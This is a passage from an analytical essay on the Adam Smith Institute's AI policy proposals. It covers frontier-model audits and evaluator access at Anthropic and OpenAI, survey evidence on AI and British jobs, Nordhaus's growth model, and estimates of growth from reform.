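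This suits the institute's belief in learning by experiment, but it depends on being able to measure the outcome. A government can count injuries from driverless cars and withdraw accreditation from a regulator with a bad record. With superintelligence, it could not compare regulators by counting disasters and would have to rely on indirect signs, such as test results. The paper also leaves open who would choose and pay each regulator. If developers did, regulators might compete to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling risky mortgage investments paid for the ratings.

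The Great British AI Prizes would reward progress on problems such as keeping AI under human control and understanding why it made a decision. Private donors could provide the initial funding, though the paper gives no sums. A prize suits a sponsor who does not know which method will work, because it pays only for results. But researchers need money and compute before they have results, and judges may struggle to agree on whether someone has made progress on alignment.

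The paper argued against the government building its own superintelligence. A government project would compete with private firms and probably fall behind them, and it might worsen an international race. If ministers insisted on a public language model, alignment researchers should be able to use it.

### Thresholds, access and the argument from ignorance

Axiotes and Bolland do not define the "largest" or "riskiest" training runs. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Donald Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. The paper's figure for GPT-4 is equivalent to 2.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one. A fixed limit also goes out of date. By the paper's figures, GPT-4 used about 11,600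 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program (the paper gives 1,158 times, an arithmetical slip). A small model may also be dangerous if it specialises in biology, which is why Biden's order set a much lower limit of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Someone would have to revise the limit regularly, and the companies under supervision would know most about where to set it, so Lawson's warning about concentrated interests applies. Axiotes and Bolland cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who asked the US Congress in May 2023 for licensing, safety standards and independent audits. A high threshold is less likely to shut out smaller rivals, because a company that can pay for one of the world's largest training runs can pay for an audit. Large firms would gain more of an advantage if officials later lowered the threshold or required audits of every company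 that adapts a big model.

The paper promises "unobtrusive" monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with its demand for access to laboratories' data, algorithms and compute. The scheme would not apply to most AI companies, but it would be very intrusive for the few it covered. Each auditor with a copy of a model would also be another target for thieves.

The blog's argument from ignorance is weak against the reporting duties, because they produce knowledge. Officials could compare each developer's forecast with what happened, and after ten training runs they would know how well developers can predict what they are building. The argument is stronger against advance approval, because an official who refuses permission must judge a model that does not yet exist. The paper also fails Lawson's cost-benefit test, because it does not estimate what monitoring and audits would cost.

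### From the taskforce to voluntary access

Axiotes and Bolland wanted to put the monitoring system in the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers argued that only governments can run some tests, because those tests concern national security and require secret knowledge. Axiotes and Bolland's paper does not give this reason for public involvement.

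The AI Security Institute now spends £66 million a year and tests leading models before and after release. It says companies give it privileged access to their development methods. It therefore does some of the work the paper proposed, but it depends on companies' cooperation and lists no legal power to demand a report before training, compel an audit or stop a release. If the imaginary London company kept its halfway result to itself, the institute might never learn of it.

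The Adam Smith Institute does not appear to have published anything that names the AI Safety Institute or the AI Security Institute. The closest it has to a view is Axiotes and Bolland's wish to give the taskforce more to do, which they expressed before either name existed.

Companies have begun to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals. METR publishes its own conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

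It soon used that right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence because it could help other developers advance faster.

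OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, which the nonprofit is doing without payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether they get further access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

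Altman had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In his newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the company had fallen short of its promise but welcomed the step because nobody had forced OpenAI to take it.

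A believer in permissionless innovation could point out that companies gave all this access without a British law, and that it goes well beyond what ARC Evals got in 2023. But this is roughly what one would expect under the public-goods argument, in which companies supply some safety but too little. The access is partial, and companies can tighten its terms later. A law could stop them withdrawing access or choosing their own auditors, but it would not remove their reasons for secrecy. Transluce's agreement suggests a way around that. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a compulsory scheme could send it to the AI Security Institute instead.

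## How the institute expects AI to affect jobs and British growth

Tim Worstall applies the argument from ignorance to employment as well as to regulation. He expects AI to replace many jobs and thinks Britain will be richer for it, as long as people are free to try new kinds of work. Lawson is also optimistic, as are Axiotes and Bolland, but all three include plans in case unemployment rises. Ostle and Palmer calculate that their reforms could add £428 billion to British output by 2036, but do not estimate the effect of AI.

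### Why Worstall calls jobs a cost

Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, warned in his annual Mansion House speech that AI could bring mass unemployment unless ministers acted. Worstall accepts in his reply, the Adam Smith Institute's *Sadiq Khan means ministers must do less, right?*, that AI is useful only if it replaces jobs. When AI does so, it raises labour productivity, which is output per hour worked or per worker. People can then make the same goods with less labour, leaving some labour spare.

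In the Adam Smith Institute's *You can’t plan in the face of ignorance*, Worstall argues that people want an infinite number of things done, so spare labour can always go to something less pressing. Nobody knows in advance what that will be, so he again recommends experiment and wants ministers to repeal the laws that hinder it.

Lawson's view has some historical support. He points out that England and Wales had about a million agricultural labourers in 1871 and now have fewer than 100,000, yet this decline did not lead to permanent mass unemployment.

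Worstall concedes that higher productivity causes unemployment if the economy fails to grow. He and Khan therefore agree about the danger but propose different remedies. Worstall's description of jobs as a cost is true only for the economy as a whole. For workers, a job is how they get a share of what the economy produces. A dismissed typist loses that share at once, while the firm's customers and owners benefit.

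### The Morgan Stanley survey

In January 2026, newspapers reported on the investment bank Morgan Stanley's survey of firms that had used AI for at least a year. It covered five industries: consumer staples and retail, property, transport, healthcare equipment and cars. According to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026), British firms said that AI had raised their productivity by an average of 11.5 per cent and caused net job losses of 8 per cent in a year. In *This means Britain is doing better, not worse, from AI*, Worstall welcomed both results.

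Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit of output. After a year of AI, 92 still have their jobs and each produces 1.115 units, making about 102.6. If the other eight find work as productive as their old jobs, they add eight units and the total is about 110.6. If they find no work, output has risen by only 2.6 units and eight people are unemployed. About three-quarters of the possible gain therefore depends on whether those eight find equally productive work, so Worstall is right to concentrate on them.

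American firms reported similar productivity gains but a 2 per cent rise in jobs, according to Morgan Stanley's *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026). In the same example, 100 workers become 102 and produce about 113.7 units. Worstall attributes the difference to bureaucracy, which he says stops British people from setting up new businesses and expanding old ones.

The survey cannot confirm this, because it did not follow workers who left. If a shop manager moves to a firm outside the survey, that still counts as a lost job. The losses also include posts that firms left empty when somebody resigned. The bank chose industries where it expected AI to have large effects soon. Its head of thematic research, Stephen Byrd, said the results probably showed the worst case for employment.

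A broader survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller effects. It covered almost 6,000 executives at representative samples of firms in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia. More than 90 per cent reported no effect of AI on employment over the previous three years, and 89 per cent reported none on productivity. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and AI has advanced considerably since then.

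### Other explanations for weak British hiring

Britain's firms did not cut unusually many posts. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a license to reduce headcount* gives the figures behind the net losses:

| Country | Jobs lost | New hires | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 23% | 15% | 8% |
| Japan | 24% | 17% | 7% |
| Germany | 24% | 20% | 4% |
| Australia | 24% | 20% | 4% |

Weak hiring accounts for the whole difference between Britain and the other three. This fits Worstall's view that new work is not appearing, but it does not show why. German firms hired more than British ones even though Germany protects employees more strictly against dismissal. In 2020 Lawson argued that Britain could adapt to AI, citing a World Economic Forum ranking that put its labour market sixth in the world for efficiency.

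Insurance Journal mentions several other pressures on British employers, including large rises in the minimum wage, higher national insurance contributions and slow growth. When sales are flat, a firm that becomes more productive has little reason to hire. Vacancies in occupations that AI is likely to affect, such as software development and consulting, had fallen by 37 per cent since 2022. Other vacancies had fallen by 26 per cent, so much of the slump probably has causes other than AI.

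Abolishing permits would not change the minimum wage or national insurance, though Worstall could fairly reply that these are government policies too. Ostle and Palmer do propose changes to employment law, and they estimate that reducing Britain's employment protection to the American level would add 0.94 per cent to the economy. That would be useful, but it is small compared with the gap in the survey.

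That gap also varies by industry. Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock* reports on a second Morgan Stanley survey, which covered banking, software, computer hardware, semiconductors and professional services. British firms reported net job losses of 6 per cent, against an average of 5 per cent, whereas in the first survey their losses were twice the average.

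### Lawson's estimate and his four scenarios

Lawson estimated in 2020 that 30 to 40 per cent of British work was at high risk of automation. The range comes from other people's studies, most of which adapt a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. Frey and Osborne asked machine learning researchers to judge 70 occupations and extended the results to 702, using official descriptions of each job. They rated a job as safer if it needed dexterity, creativity or social skill. Deloitte and the Bank of England each got 35 per cent for Britain, but their agreement is weak evidence because both used Frey and Osborne's model.

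Two studies associated with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked more closely at the tasks within each job. They put the British figure at 10 and 12 per cent, and one got only 3 per cent when it used a British skills survey. Lawson reports these results and warns that all such estimates are subjective, but his headline range excludes them. He also stresses that jobs at risk will not necessarily be lost, because employers may keep the workers and change their tasks.

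The Frey and Osborne method rated low-paid jobs as the most exposed, and Deloitte found that British jobs paying under £30,000 were five times more vulnerable. This ranking has become less reliable because language models are now good at writing, programming and analysis, which many well-paid jobs involve.

Because the numbers are so uncertain, Lawson prefers to plan for four scenarios, which he sets out in a "Technological Unemployment Matrix":

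| | Labour market adapts quickly | Labour market adapts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **AI mostly helps workers** | Mass prosperity | Most people gain, some groups lose heavily |
| **AI mostly replaces workers** | Many people change jobs, with short spells of unemployment | Mass unemployment |

He thinks prosperity is the most likely result, with some temporary unemployment and a few groups who lose badly. He gives the example of handloom weavers, who fell into poverty as power looms spread. He also extended the institute's belief in trial and error to the state, calling for the government to spend about £1 billion of the welfare budget on experiments, such as retraining vouchers, to help people who stay out of work.

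The matrix shows why the same technology could have different effects in two countries. But it separates the speed of adjustment from what AI can do. A flexible labour market helps a redundant worker only if there is another job for which employers would rather hire a person than use AI.

### Robot taxes and the negative income tax

A robot tax would charge firms that replace workers with machines, either to slow automation or to pay for welfare. Lawson rejects it as badly conceived, harmful to progress and ineffective in a global economy. A robot is hard to define, since accounting software also replaces workers. The tax would also fall on investment that raises productivity, and firms could avoid it by automating abroad.

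The best argument for such a tax is that governments already favour machines. A British employer pays national insurance on a clerk's wages but not on the software that replaces the clerk. A free-market economist could answer that the government should cut the tax on employment instead of taxing machines. That works as long as wages provide enough revenue. If most income went to the owners of machines, a government would have to tax that income somehow to pay for the support that Lawson recommends.

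That support is a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a threshold a fraction of the shortfall. With a hypothetical threshold of £20,000 and a rate of 50 per cent, someone with no earnings would receive £10,000, and someone earning £12,000 would receive £4,000. The payment shrinks gradually as earnings rise, so earning more always increases a person's total income.

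Axiotes and Bolland suggest considering a negative income tax if unemployment reaches about 10 per cent, a figure they admit is arbitrary. They also want trials beforehand. Unemployment passed 10 per cent in the 1980s and again in the early 1990s for reasons unrelated to AI, so reaching that level again would not show that AI was the cause. And if AI lowered wages while people stayed in work, unemployment might never reach the threshold.

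### The claim that wages would rise 200 per cent a year

Worstall dismisses the fear that a small minority will capture the benefits of AI. He writes that a Nobel laureate studied an economy in which machines do everything and capitalists take all the profits, and found that wages rise by 200 per cent a year. He does not name the laureate, but an earlier Computer Weekly article, *Want a 200% pay rise?*, makes the same claim and credits it to William Nordhaus, who shared the economics prize in 2018.

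Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, examined whether better computers could make economic growth accelerate without limit. In his model:

growth of output = α × (growth of capital's productivity + growth of the capital stock) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

In a competitive economy, α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Nordhaus held the number of workers constant and assumed capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year. He set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital, at 1.25. Any value above 1 means capital's share grows as machines improve. As α approaches 1, growth speeds up every year and depends almost entirely on machines, which people use to build more machines.

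Wage growth in this simulation reaches 200 per cent a year only in year 80, a delay Worstall leaves out. He also equates wages with consumption, although capitalists consume too. By year 80 capital receives almost all income, and Nordhaus says that politics, taxes and inheritance will determine how people share it.

The result also depends on workers remaining useful. Nordhaus considers a second version in which information technology can fully replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones. In that version, skilled wages rise sharply, while unskilled wages fall along with the price of the machines. He compares the unskilled to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who were paid extra for adding columns of figures in their heads until adding machines arrived.

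Nordhaus offered the 200 per cent figure as a property of a model, not as a forecast. He applied six tests to American data, mostly up to 2014. Four were negative or ambiguous, and the other two suggested that explosive growth was about a century away or more. The tests predate modern AI, so they are weak evidence about its pace today.

### If AI can do the new jobs too

Unlimited wants guarantee demand for output, but not for human labour. People who left the farms had other work because a tractor could not run a shop or nurse a patient. A superintelligence might be able to do the new office jobs as fast as entrepreneurs invented them, and robots might later do the same for manual work.

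One reply is that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. Compute and robots would be limited, so their owners would use them for the tasks where machines had the greatest advantage over people, and leave the rest to people. But that work might not pay enough to live on. If running a machine cost £1 an hour, nobody would pay a person much more than that for the same work.

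Economic models do not yield a single forecast of how AI will affect wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation, which takes tasks away from workers, and investment, which gives workers more capital to use. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they can collapse if machines eventually master every task that people can do. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly increase growth and reduce labour's share of income, while wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how scarce natural resources are.

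Market forces also limit what owners can take. Computer Weekly cites other work by Nordhaus to argue that consumers have received about 97 per cent of the value of past innovations, because competition pushes prices down. It adds that many people own shares through their pensions. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects to assuming that labour's share will fall to zero, and wants economists to derive the result from the supply of and demand for capital. These are good reasons to doubt that a few owners will get everything. But lower prices are little help to somebody with no wage, and people with small pensions or none would gain little from higher profits.

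### The 2023 paper's growth figures

Axiotes and Bolland give a conservative and an optimistic estimate of what AI could do for the world economy. The conservative one comes from the bank Goldman Sachs, which estimated that generative AI could make the world economy 7 per cent larger over ten years. This is a one-off rise, equivalent to about 0.7 per cent a year. The optimistic estimate is growth of 30 per cent a year, which would make the economy nearly 14 times larger over the same period.

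The second figure comes from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. Davidson used 30 per cent as the threshold for "explosive" growth and concluded that advanced AI could plausibly bring it about this century if it could replace people in nearly all work, including research. The executive summary of the 2023 paper omits this condition and says that systems short of superintelligence could produce such growth.

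Other estimates fall between the two or below both. The only British figure here is from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, cited in Insurance Journal. Yotzov and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate for American labour productivity, one by the economist Daron Acemoglu for the United States, and one by Florian Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund for Europe. The Acemoglu and Misch estimates are for total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain.

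| Estimate | What it covers | Size | Rough yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US total factor productivity | 0.66% over ten years | 0.07 points |
| Misch and colleagues | European total factor productivity | 1.1% over five years | 0.2 points |
| Executives in *Firm Data on AI* | Productivity at firms in four countries | 1.4% over three years | 0.5 points |
| Goldman Sachs | World output | 7% over ten years | 0.7 points |
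| Office for Budget Responsibility | UK productivity growth | Up to 0.8 points within a decade | Up to 0.8 points |
| Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity | 1.5 points a year for ten years | 1.5 points |

Acemoglu's estimate relies on studies of much weaker models than those now available, so it may be too low. Even so, 0.8 points a year would be a large gain for Britain, where productivity has barely grown since the financial crisis.

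### The British Compute Reserve and other 2023 proposals

Axiotes and Bolland proposed a British Compute Reserve to help AI companies and researchers in Britain. The government would commit £1 billion over five years, rising to £10 billion if demand justified it, to rent specialised chips from cloud companies. They said it could get discounts of more than 70 per cent on the pay-as-you-go price by signing long contracts. It would resell the capacity to departments, universities and charities, with the largest subsidies for charities working on AI safety. Private firms might be able to buy some later.

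They wanted to help universities in particular. In 2022, companies released 32 significant machine learning models and universities released three.

The scheme partly follows free-market principles. The state would not own data centres, which the paper says it is bad at running, and suppliers would compete for each batch of orders. Subsidising safety research also fits the paper's argument that safety is a public good.

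But a five-year contract requires the government to forecast how much compute people will need and which chips they will want, which Worstall says nobody can do. The paper mentions Nvidia's A100 chip, which already had a faster successor in 2023. The paper says the government could sell any surplus to private companies and recover its money. But a surplus is most likely if demand falls or better chips appear, and buyers would then pay less than the government did. The contract's discount compensates the government for taking that risk. A voucher that researchers could spend with any supplier would subsidise the same work and leave more of the risk with the cloud companies.

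The other proposals are closer to the institute's usual programme. The authors call Britain's 25 per cent corporation tax uncompetitive and point to Ireland's 12.5 per cent, but do not name a target rate. They want easier access to the High Potential Individual visa, which admits graduates of leading foreign universities, and auctions for some other visas. They say that building on about 1 per cent of the green belt, the protected land around cities, could provide a million homes. They cite earlier institute research suggesting that letting streets vote for denser building, together with other housing reforms, could add up to 30 per cent to GDP. The institute's 2026 estimate of the gain from housing reform is about a fifth of that.

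### What the Growth Agenda measures

Ostle and Palmer rank their 14 barriers by how much the economy would gain if the government removed them, using estimates from existing research that they adapted to Britain. Planning comes first, at 7.05 per cent of GDP, including 6.1 per cent from housing. Energy follows at 4.75 per cent, mostly from reducing industrial electricity prices to French levels. Cutting corporation tax to 19 per cent would add only 0.3 per cent, which suggests that the tax cut in the 2023 paper would do little for the economy as a whole.

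The 14 estimates add up to about 18 per cent. Because many are uncertain and some overlap, the authors give a range of 10 to 20 per cent. Applying the lower end to a forecast economy of £4.3 trillion in 2036 gives the £428 billion, or £4,700 per person in 2025 prices. The institute's press release says "at least £428bn", which is too confident for estimates the authors describe as orders of magnitude.

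The reforms would mainly raise the level of output rather than its long-term growth rate. If they took ten years, a 10 per cent gain would raise growth by about one percentage point a year for that decade. The institute expects some lasting increase in growth afterwards but does not estimate its size.

The energy figure also estimates what Britain might gain if its electricity prices matched France's, but it doesn't show that the proposed reforms would achieve this. The authors themselves expect more North Sea drilling to have little effect on power prices.

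None of the 14 estimates is for AI, so the £428 billion does not include a separate gain from it. The closest item is the repeal of Britain's data protection regime, worth 0.4 per cent, which would affect every business that holds personal data, including AI companies. Cheaper electricity and easier planning would also make data centres cheaper to build. Some of the growth other economists expect from AI may depend on these reforms, so adding an AI forecast to the institute's total could count part of the gain twice.
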